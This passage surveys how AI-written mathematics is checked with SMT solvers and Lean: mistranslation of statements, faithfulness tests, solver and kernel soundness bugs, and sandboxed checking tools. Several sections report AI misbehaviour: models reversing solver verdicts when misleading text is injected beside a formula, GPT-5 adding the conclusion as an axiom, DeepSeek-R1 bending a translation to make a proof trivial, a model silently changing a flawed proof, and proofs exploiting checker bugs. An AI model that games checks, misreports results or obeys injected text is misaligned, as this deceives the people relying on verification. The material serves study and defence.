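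A quick test can catch some bad translations. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, ran Z3 twice on each translated puzzle, once with the question and once with its negation. Every puzzle had a definite answer, true or false, so Z3 should have found exactly one of the two versions satisfiable. If both runs gave the same result, the translation had to be wrong, and the model tried to repair it. Accuracy was already so high that repairs could add little. With three worked examples in the prompt, they raised one small model's score from 99.3% to 100% and left two others unchanged.

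The test is less conclusive for a mathematical step. Two "unsat" verdicts still mean that the premises contradict each other. But two "sat" verdicts can mean either that the translation lost a premise or that the step doesn't follow, as when a proof infers b = c from ab = ac without ruling out a = 0. The test also misses any mistranslation that gives a definite but wrong answer.

Z3 can also compare a translation with an independent reading of the same sentence. It searches for a case in which the two formulas disagree, and "unsat" means they are equivalent. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gets the independent reading from a hand-built grammar of English. The system answers a question only if it can confirm every translated sentence, and it abstains when Z3 returns "unknown". On three logic benchmarks, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions.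 These benchmarks use simple English sentences, and mathematical prose would be much harder for such a grammar to cover.

### Reporting the verdict

A language model often explains the solver's result to the user, and it can misreport that result. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, gave five small open models verdicts that had passed an independent check. With neutral instructions, four of the models always reported the verdict correctly, while the other, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed it four times.

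The models were much less reliable when misleading text appeared in or beside the formula, such as a note that the solver's verdict was out of date. They then reversed the verdict in 61% of cases. Warning them not to trust such text reduced this to 14%. In more than half of the reversals, the model repeated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a program that monitored only the repeated verdict would have missed the error.

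The formulas were simple combinations of true-or-false variables, and the text was a deliberate attack, so the 61% isn't an estimate of how often a model would misreport an ordinary mathematical check. But a refutation check adds a chance of confusion, because "unsatisfiable" sounds like a failure even though it means that the step is right. Huang and Deng's remedy is to have an ordinary program, rather than the language model, convert the verdict into the answer. In MATH-VF, the critic instead reads Z3's output and then gives its own judgement.

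### How far can a solver's answer be trusted?

A "satisfiable" verdict that comes with values is easy to check without trusting the solver. For example, if Z3 gives a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2 as a counterexample to the claim that ab = ac implies b = c, a reader can substitute the values and see that ab and ac are both 0 while b and c differ.

An "unsatisfiable" result is harder to check, because it means that no values satisfy the formula. Without further evidence, the user has to trust the solver, which is a far larger program than a proof assistant's kernel. Z3 and its main rival, cvc5, each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

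Both solvers have bugs. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) generated large numbers of unusual formulas, ran them through both solvers and looked for disagreements. It found 45 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. One bug made cvc5 reject a valid solution to a formula about sequences, but only when the formula also contained a quantifier that barely affected its meaning.

The number of bugs doesn't measure how often a solver gives a wrong answer, because crashes count as bugs too and the formulas were designed to trigger bugs. Many of the bugs are in new or specialized features that few mathematical solutions would use. A wrong verdict on a typical school-level step is probably much more likely to come from a bad translation than from a solver bug.

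A solver can supply a proof certificate along with "unsatisfiable", so that users don't have to trust the solver. Suppose the premises are x + y ≤ 4 and x − y ≤ 2, and the claim is x ≤ 3, whose negation is x > 3. Adding the premises gives 2x ≤ 6, and doubling the negated claim gives 2x > 6, a contradiction. The certificate only has to list the multipliers 1, 1 and 2, and a very small program can check the arithmetic. By Farkas' lemma, contradictory linear inequalities over the real numbers always have a certificate of this kind. Other kinds of reasoning need longer certificates that record each inference.

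### Outside solvers inside a proof assistant

Proof assistants can use SMT solvers without having to trust them. Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which filled the gaps in the proof sketches described earlier, works roughly as follows:

1. It selects facts from Isabelle's libraries that look relevant to the goal, often several hundred of them.
2. It translates the goal and these facts for the outside provers.
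3. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer notes which facts the proof used. Usually there are only a few.
4. Isabelle's own tactics try to prove the goal again from those facts, and the kernel checks the result.

The outside prover mainly narrows the search, so a bug in it or in Sledgehammer's translation does no more harm than a faulty tactic. But Isabelle's tactics may be too weak to reproduce a correct outside proof, in which case the last stage fails and the goal stays unproved.

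*Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a Lean tactic that translates proofs from the SMT solver cvc5 into Lean, step by step. The solver writes a proof when it finds a goal's negation unsatisfiable, and Lean's kernel checks the whole translated proof. The tactic supports about 200 of cvc5's proof rules, or roughly 30%. These cover the most common kinds of goals, but the tactic may fail on a correct proof that uses any other rule.

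*Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) describes another Lean tactic, QuerySMT, which uses hints from cvc5, such as intermediate facts, to write an ordinary Lean proof script without having to copy cvc5's proof. The user can read and edit the script, which no longer depends on cvc5. In one example, neither of two existing Lean tactics, `grind` and `duper`, could prove the goal alone, but QuerySMT succeeded by using `grind` to prove cvc5's hints and `duper` to combine them.

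## Does the formal statement say what the solution says?

A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the original text, because it never receives that text. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a translator that should put "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean but writes "there are infinitely many prime numbers" instead. Both are theorems, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the second without any indication that the user wanted the first.

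Running more kernels doesn't help detect a mistranslation, because they all receive the same formal statement. To compare the meaning of the original text with that of the formal statement, a program would first need to translate the text into a formal language, which is the task being tested. Every test of faithfulness therefore either relies on a human or machine reader that can make mistakes, or looks only for particular symptoms of a bad translation.

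### Kinds of mistranslation

A mistranslation can cause a false acceptance if it makes the statement easier to prove, and it can cause a false rejection or an inconclusive result if it makes the statement false or harder to prove.

The variables may range over the wrong numbers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With the variables renamed, it is:

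```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. If the formal statement uses natural numbers and doesn't require them to be positive, it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, but nobody can prove it, so a correct proof of the real theorem would fail the check.

A translation can also misstate the problem. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Victoria needs at least 550 donuts, sold by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen. Her lowest cost is $344.54, for 46 dozen. The translator Kimina set the price at $7.49 per donut, which makes the lowest cost $4,134.48 and the correct answer false.

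Arithmetic in Lean can differ from ordinary arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this to build a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. In effect, the statement was:

```lean
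∀ n : ℕ, 6 ≤ n → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0
```

Setting p = q = 3 satisfies the last equation for every n in the range, because 6 − n is 0 whenever n is at least 6. The equation is therefore not equivalent to p + q = n, although it looks as if it is. Six separate kernel checks accepted the proof.

A missing hypothesis can make a theorem false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded set) attains its maximum. Textbooks usually don't state that the set must be nonempty, but the Lean version must, because the empty set is compact and a function has no maximum on it.

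They also show what happens when a translator swaps "for every" and "there exists". In the original theorem, a single point x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. After the swap, x can depend on y, so the statement is trivially true (take x = y) and a prover model will easily prove it.

Hypotheses can also contradict each other, as in the earlier example where a translator made x a whole number although 3ˣ = 5.

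A formal conclusion may be weaker than the written one. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Among the 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

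A definition may not mean what its name suggests. Lean functions must return a value for every input, even when mathematicians would call the result undefined. For a set of natural numbers, `sInf` returns the smallest member, or 0 if the set is empty. Bastounis and colleagues use it to define the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, but Lean continues with n = 0.

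### What each test catches and misses

Compilation catches bad syntax, names that don't exist in the library, and objects of the wrong type. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) reports that the share of machine translations that compile rose from about 53% to about 76% in two years. But every example above except the donuts compiles, and Kimina's donut statement failed only because of a separate type error.

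Searching for a proof would reject the maximum theorem without its extra hypothesis, but it would accept the version with the swapped quantifiers.

A vacuity check looks for contradictory hypotheses. *Don't Trust: Verify* did this by trying to prove `False` from them. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) instead replace the conclusion of the finished proof with a meaningless placeholder and compile it again. If it still compiles, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

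This check caught an error that every model-based check had missed. The source described the zeros of a special function in one quarter of the complex plane, ordered by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a sequence containing all these zeros, ordered by increasing real part. No such sequence exists, because the zeros' real parts get arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero has the smallest real part and could come first. However, the check needs a finished proof and can't detect a translation that is consistent but wrong.

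Mei and Douglas use back-translation, as HERMES does. They hide the comments in the Lean code from the translating model, so that it has to describe what the code means rather than what its author intended. A second model then compares the translation with the original, because a single model may detect a mismatch and ignore it.

A back-translation check can miss the same details that the original translation missed. *FMC* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an olympiad problem about the angle bisectors of a triangle. The Lean version required each angle to lie between 0° and 180° but didn't require the three to add up to 180°, and it left out half of what the problem asked for. It still passed both compilation and the back-translation check. The pipeline's reported "semantic consistency" of 81.74% is therefore only a model's estimate of how many translations are faithful.

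A judging model can instead compare the Lean statement with the original directly, a task that suits models well. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, gave models misleading Lean snippets and found that they could often explain what the code meant but frequently mispredicted whether it would compile. For their own benchmark, the team used Lean to check the syntax, and a model and two human experts to check the meaning.

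The newest judges do well when they have all the information they need: GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% on such items in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026). But when context was missing and the right verdict was "undecidable", it gave that verdict only 28.2% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 only 2.4%. Missing context matters because authors define mathematical terms differently. Some count equilateral triangles as isosceles, while Euclid's definition excludes them, so the same Lean statement can be faithful to one book but not to another.

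Numerical evaluation substitutes numbers and checks whether the statement holds. At n = 20, it shows that 3 + 3 isn't a Goldbach pair. It can also catch errors in the original text. One problem in a graduate-level collection states a bound on the error of a Taylor series. For eᶻ, the bound would require a constant C with |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z, which is impossible. The Lean translation was faithful, so the model judges passed it, and only Mei and Douglas's numerical check flagged the statement. Numerical evaluation is of little use for definitions, limits and infinite sums, and it can't detect that a true statement covers fewer cases than the original.

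### Proving that two versions are equivalent

If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can check the new statement against it by trying to prove each from the other. Wu and colleagues tested their 2025 translator this way, and it passed on 40.5% of the problems in one benchmark and 26.7% in another.

Any two provable statements imply each other, because a proof of B is also a proof of "if A, then B". By that standard, "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" are equivalent. The method therefore works only if the prover is too weak to prove B from scratch. Wu and colleagues allowed it a single search command and required the proof to use the other statement. These restrictions also reject some versions that are equivalent, so the two percentages probably understate the translator's accuracy.

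Mohammad and Sheikh check the formal statement without needing a trusted version. A model reads the original text and writes "probes", which are claims that should follow from the theorem, claims that should imply it, and claims that should do neither. Lean then tests how each probe relates to the formal statement, with a 30-second limit. For example, a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, but one translation of this theorem left out "closed". The function 1/x exposed the error because it is continuous between 0 and 1 but not uniformly continuous there.

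They tested this on 2,183 pairs of ordinary and Lean statements, many of which they had broken on purpose. The table gives the percentage of wrong statements that each test flagged, with false alarms on about 3% of the correct ones (2% for compilation):

| Test | All errors | Quantifier errors | Missing hypotheses | Wrong types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 11.4 | 7 | 5 | 31 |
| Proof search | 41.2 | 46 | 62 | 18 |
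| Back-translation | 58.9 | 66 | 61 | 40 |
| Judging model | 63.3 | 74 | 67 | 42 |
| Probes | 89.6 | 94 | 93 | 66 |

The probes look much better than the alternatives, but the theory behind them has the same problem. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful translation as one that is provably equivalent to the intended theorem. The correct maximum theorem and its trivial swapped version are both provable, so they are provably equivalent, and the swapped version counts as faithful. In practice, the 30-second limit separates them. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to improve the results, but such provers would also prove more probes without using the statement under test.

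Mohammad and Sheikh also understate the error in one of their own cases. The original theorem was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements needn't have inverses, and the probes rated it faithful. The theorem is false for monoids, though Mohammad and Sheikh call the change a difference of convention. For example, the map that sends 0 to 0 and every positive whole number to 1 is a homomorphism from the non-negative whole numbers under addition to {0, 1} under maximum. Its kernel is trivial because only 0 goes to 0, but it isn't injective because 1 and 2 both go to 1.

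### Combining the tests

Mei and Douglas developed their checks while translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large reference work from the US standards agency NIST, into Lean. A statement passes if a judging model and a back-translation check both rate it faithful and it fails neither the numerical check nor the vacuity check.

They compared this combination with single judging models on three sets of statements that already had labels. In each cell, the first figure is the share of accepted statements that were wrong, and the second is the share of supposedly correct statements that the method flagged:

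| Method | Special functions | Graduate problems | Undergraduate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |

The combination let through the fewest errors but raised many more flags. Experts reviewed the flagged graduate problems that had been labeled "correct" and found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms. The numerical check did best, since all 41 of the supposedly correct statements it flagged had defects.

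The error rates depend on how many wrong statements each set contained. Mei and Douglas built the special-functions set themselves and planted errors in it modelled on past ones, which is partly why 61% of its statements were wrong. A user whose translator makes fewer mistakes should see fewer wrong statements among those accepted.

The number of statements the judge is given at once also affects its accuracy. When GPT-5.5 judged 16 special-function statements at a time instead of one, its share of wrong acceptances rose from 15.7% to 22.2%.

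The project has stated 1,326 of the library's 8,833 numbered equations in Lean. It has proofs for 1,142 of them, but only 641 have passed the faithfulness checks.

### How often do translations come out right?

People have audited only a few translators by hand. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) judged 88.1% of Kimina's first attempts on the test half of the miniF2F benchmark correct. The figure was 55.3% for Herald, another specialized translator, and 46.3% for o4-mini, a general-purpose model that could retry until its code compiled. In the audit of HERMES, 80% to 86% of single steps were translated faithfully. Mohammad and Sheikh found errors in 19.4% of the statements from the translator they tested. All these rates are for fairly short statements, and newer models may do better.

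Published accuracies can be much higher than human reviewers would give, because a model often judges the translations. With up to 128 attempts per problem, an automatic back-translation check passed a Herald translation for 97.5% of the test problems, but people accepted only 62.7%.

With one attempt per problem, the check passed 58.6% of Kimina's translations, far fewer than the 88.1% that people accepted, so it wasn't simply lenient. A likely explanation is that even a check with a modest error rate will eventually pass a wrong translation, given enough attempts. A system that keeps retranslating until the check passes is therefore partly searching for translations that the check wrongly accepts.

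Ospanov and colleagues then tested the whole process, from problem text to proof. Earlier work had reported about 97% accuracy for translation and 69% for proving, which would suggest that a system doing both could solve about two thirds of the problems. The team's main figure for the whole process was about 36%.

The table shows their results on the test half with the Kimina translator and three small provers from 2025. In the first column, any proof that Lean accepted counts. In the other two, a proof of a greatly simplified problem earns nothing:

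| Prover | Original benchmark, any accepted proof | Original benchmark, must match the competition problem | Corrected benchmark, must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 60.2% | 35.2% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.7% | 40.2% | 60.2% |
| Goedel-V2-7B | 77.5% | 49.2% | 69.7% |

Much of the loss came from the benchmark rather than the models. More than half of its problems had discrepancies between the ordinary and formal versions, and 16 formal statements were impossible to prove as written. Many others were easier than the original competition problems, for example because they covered only non-negative numbers or included the answer. After the team corrected more than 300 Lean statements, most of the gap closed. In a harder version, where the system also had to find the answers as contestants do, the best pair scored 61.5%.

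People had written those faulty statements and the field had used them for years, so human review is no guarantee of faithfulness either.

### Do models bend a translation to make it provable?

A model that writes both the formal statement and the proof can easily succeed by changing the statement. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used 303 logic puzzles in which the model had to turn each premise into an axiom, so no library limited what it could assume. A model could answer "true", "false" or "uncertain".

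The researchers found no systematic cheating when one model did everything in a single pass. Of the models' "true" and "false" answers, 94% to 98% were right, and models that couldn't find a proof usually reported that they had failed. The translation was faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong single-pass answers the researchers examined. They also told the models which answer to prove, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

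Splitting the work into two stages made things worse. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, often after a failed attempt. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second stage, but it had mistranslated some premises at the first.

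One puzzle shows both habits. Its premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs the unstated fact that those Olympics were in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial.

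A program can detect GPT-5's method by comparing the axioms before and after. DeepSeek-R1's method left nothing to compare, and the judging model did not detect it. This also weakens the study's reassuring result, since some single-pass translations may have been unfaithful in ways that nobody detected. A model has less freedom when translating mathematical problems, because most of the definitions come from Mathlib, but the loophole in Claude's Putnam proof shows that a statement can still be provable for the wrong reason.

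### When the formal proof departs from the written one

Even if the formal statement is perfect, the formal proof may not follow the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, the formal statement is already correct, and a model uses the written proof as a guide to write a Lean proof, succeeding if Lean accepts it. The second is to translate a whole text faithfully, including every definition, lemma and argument. They warn that success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is right.

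GPT-6 Astra was given an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and then wrongly treats x − 1 as non-negative. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the model replaced it with a different one.

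These are single conversations, so they don't show how often this happens. Cornish and colleagues found such repairs in many of the translators they tested. They say that a faithful translation of an invalid argument must keep the error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) also reports that models which translate whole proofs don't stay faithful when someone rewords the written proof or changes part of it.

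Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The paper proves that solutions can blow up and comes with a Lean proof. The written proof and the Lean proof differ in places. One written lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds on the effect of pressure, by different methods.

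Neither mismatch is evidence of an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness. The written argument for the first lemma is short and needs the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over a two-dimensional grid of points k to be finite, which it is. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead, which requires the extra derivative.

The second task, translating a whole text, has also gone badly in practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, and that other models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at parts of the result. One examined a book for which Meta had claimed success on 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find one without a fatal error.

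### Is faithful translation impossible to automate?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook contains a computer-generated list of polynomials. The author picks one, p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

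The algebra is trivial, but N may not exist. If the equation has a solution for every n, the remark refers to nothing, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator must refuse to translate it. The translator therefore has to know whether N exists.

No program can determine whether N exists for every polynomial. The proof uses Matiyasevich's theorem, which implies that for any program there is a polynomial p such that the equation p = 0 has a solution in whole numbers exactly when the program halts on input n. N then exists exactly when the program fails to halt on at least one input. Deciding that for all programs would be impossible even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. More complicated definitions lead to still harder questions, which is why the paper calls faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

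The mathematics is sound, but the theorem only covers a translator that must handle every text in an infinite family and must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a refusal. It does not apply to a translator that may reply "I can't tell", or to one that only has to translate a particular paper.

A translator may be able to leave the question open by using another Lean function, `Nat.find`, which returns the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. The author then has to prove what the solution had only assumed. This seems at least as faithful as refusing to translate. Using `sInf` would be a mistake, because it returns 0 when no such number exists and so hides the missing proof. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect translator of a certain kind, but it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary mathematics go wrong.

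### What the Lean proof still establishes

If the formal statement is faithful and the kernel is sound, a Lean proof establishes the theorem, whatever steps it uses. A lemma can be weaker than its counterpart in the written proof as long as it is strong enough for the steps that use it, which the kernel checks. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows "that the theorem is correct", but they object to treating it as a check of the written proof.

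Their Navier–Stokes examples fit this reply, because both concern intermediate results and neither shows that the final theorem has the wrong formal statement. To rely on that theorem, a reader has to compare its formal statement with the paper's claim. Buzzard puts this check first in his advice on judging Lean code. He considers it usually easy for an expert, except when the statement rests on thousands of lines of new definitions.

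The objection matters more to people who need the argument itself. A mathematician who wants to reuse the written bound with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code for it. A teacher who grades the bad factorization by asking a model for a Lean proof would give it full marks, and rewarding a model in training based on the same check would reinforce the error.

These readers need each written step checked separately, as in ProofFlow. The kernel would then reject the wrong factorization, and the lemma with m + 4 derivatives would need its own proof.

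## When the checker accepts, can the acceptance be trusted?

A proof assistant can accept a false theorem even when the formal statement is faithful. The proof may contain a gap that a successful build doesn't reveal, or the software may have a bug. In 2026 language models became good at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including some with correctness proofs.

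### What a user has to trust

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted theorem to follow from the system's axioms. In Lean, it consists of:

- the logic, whose rules and axioms must not lead to a contradiction
- the kernel, which must apply those rules correctly
- the compiler, which turns the kernel's source code into machine code
- the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and calculates with very large numbers
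- the machine and its operating system.

The logic is probably the safest part. To reassure mathematicians who are used to set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. It encodes ZFC, the standard set theory, in the kind of type theory Lean uses, and encodes a version of that type theory in ZFC with extra axioms. These axioms assert that there are inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Mario Carneiro did the same for Lean's own logic in 2019, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) recounts. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore produce one in this well-studied set theory.

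Nobody can remove the remaining assumption entirely, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that for some theorems, though, users only have to assume consistency. Goldbach's conjecture is one example, because a program can check it for any particular even number. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and Lean could prove that by a finite calculation, which would contradict any Lean proof of the conjecture. So if Lean's logic is consistent and proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. More complicated statements can require the stronger assumption that the logic proves only true statements.

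The software under the kernel is much larger than the kernel. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes a memory bug in the Lean 4 runtime's file-reading code that affected every version up to April 2026. The bug was outside the kernel, but a kernel can give wrong answers if something else corrupts its memory.

### What a successful build leaves open

Lean lets an author postpone a proof by writing the placeholder `sorry`, which makes Lean assume the statement. Suppose a model has wrongly decided that the herd contains 134 camels:

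```lean
import Mathlib

theorem camels (c d : ℕ) (heads : c + d = 180)
    (humps : 2 * c + d = 304) : c = 134 := by sorry

theorem dromedaries (c d : ℕ) (heads : c + d = 180)
    (humps : 2 * c + d = 304) : d = 46 := by
  have h := camels c d heads humps
  omega

#print axioms dromedaries   -- the list includes sorryAx
```

The build succeeds, although there are 56 dromedaries. Lean warns about the first theorem, but a checking program that looks only for errors will miss the warning. The editor even shows blue check marks beside the second theorem, because its proof is complete if one accepts the first theorem.

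The last line prints an axiom report, a list of everything the theorem and its dependencies assume without proof. The three standard axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are harmless. The entry `sorryAx` means that the theorem or one of its dependencies contains a placeholder. Any other entry is an axiom that somebody added, and it could be the conclusion itself, as in many of GPT-5's logic-puzzle proofs.

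Models do leave placeholders in proofs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of one model on one benchmark that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they contained placeholders. It also cites a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition. An axiom report would expose the placeholders but not the shortcut, because definitions are part of what the statement means.

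The axiom report also shows whether a proof uses native evaluation, in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. This saves time but makes the proof depend on the compiler and on every function that the calculation uses. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes how it found a bug in one of Lean's text-handling functions, with help from GPT-5.6, and used it to get check marks beside a tiny, meaningless "proof" of the theorem. The bug was not in the kernel, and the axiom report showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's manual warns that external checkers can't check proofs that use native evaluation because they don't have access to the compiler.

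An axiom report is only reliable if nothing has tampered with Lean. Lean files can contain programs that run during the build, which is how users write new tactics. A hostile program could bypass the kernel, change how Lean interprets a theorem or damage the computer. Buzzard writes on Xena that when Anthropic asked him to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he compiled the code in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. He did this because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

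The Lean manual now distinguishes "honest" proofs, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit the system. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second category, whatever the model was trying to do. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator, which works as follows:

1. A trusted person writes the formal statement in a separate file, the "challenge".
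2. Comparator builds the model's proof in a sandbox.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data with no code that could run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it sends this data through the kernel, checks the axioms, and confirms that the theorem matches the challenge.

Each of these checks excludes more than the one before:

| Check | What it newly excludes | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
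| Build without errors or warnings | Unfinished proofs in this file, faulty tactics | The imported files |
| Axiom report | Placeholders and added axioms anywhere | The process that prints the report |
| Replay of the compiled files through the kernel | Theorems that skipped the kernel | The compiled files' format, and that the build didn't compromise the computer |
| Comparator | Interference from the build, a substituted theorem | The challenge, the sandbox, Comparator and the kernel |
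| Comparator with several kernels | A bug in only one of the kernels | The logic, and that the kernels don't share a bug |

### The kernel bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows. Lean 3 had no reported soundness bugs in its kernel. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that some appeared in Lean 4 after its developers extended the kernel, mainly to make it faster. Such bugs were rare until 2026, when language models made them easier to find.

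In March, a search assisted by a language model found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. In July, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a soundness bug in Lean. According to the July 22 release notes from Lean (2026), exploiting it required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was safe because it runs the two in separate processes.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it.

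Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof combined two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel omitted a check on nested inductive types, which are data types such as a tree in which each node contains a list of smaller trees. Nanoda performed that check but omitted a different one. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but Kumar's repository used a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

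On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later. Separating the kernel from the build did not protect against this bug. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), it worked even against Comparator.

A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because it copied the official treatment of inductive types. Carneiro is developing a proof that lean4lean is correct, but the proof didn't yet cover this part. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. This suggests that kernels written in different languages can still share a mistake if one follows the other's design.

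Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to help the Lean team find more programming mistakes in the kernel. By August 1 the team had fixed all the mistakes found by then, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one. Lean 4.34.0 later fixed three soundness issues found in OpenAI's testing, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two different proofs of `False`.

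More bugs came to light in how Rocq's kernel checks that every recursive definition eventually stops. The kernel needs this check because a proof in Rocq, as in Lean, is a kind of program, and a "proof" that simply called itself forever could otherwise pass as a proof of anything. An August entry in the bug tracker of Red Hat (2026) describes a flaw that let some endless definitions through. Another entry from Red Hat (2026) describes a similar flaw, fixed in Rocq 9.2.0, that could be triggered without plug-ins or unsafe settings. Rocq's axiom report showed no problem with the resulting proof of `False`, because the report lists a proof's assumptions and can't reveal that the kernel has applied a rule incorrectly.

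### Several kernels, some of them verified

Lean 4.35.0, released in October, made it much easier to check a project with several kernels. The command `lake check` exports a project and re-checks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. Adding `--paranoid` runs four other kernels as well: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, whereas the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer.

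Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Claude wrote the kernel and its consistency proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The consistency proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type becomes a set and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. `False` becomes the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`.

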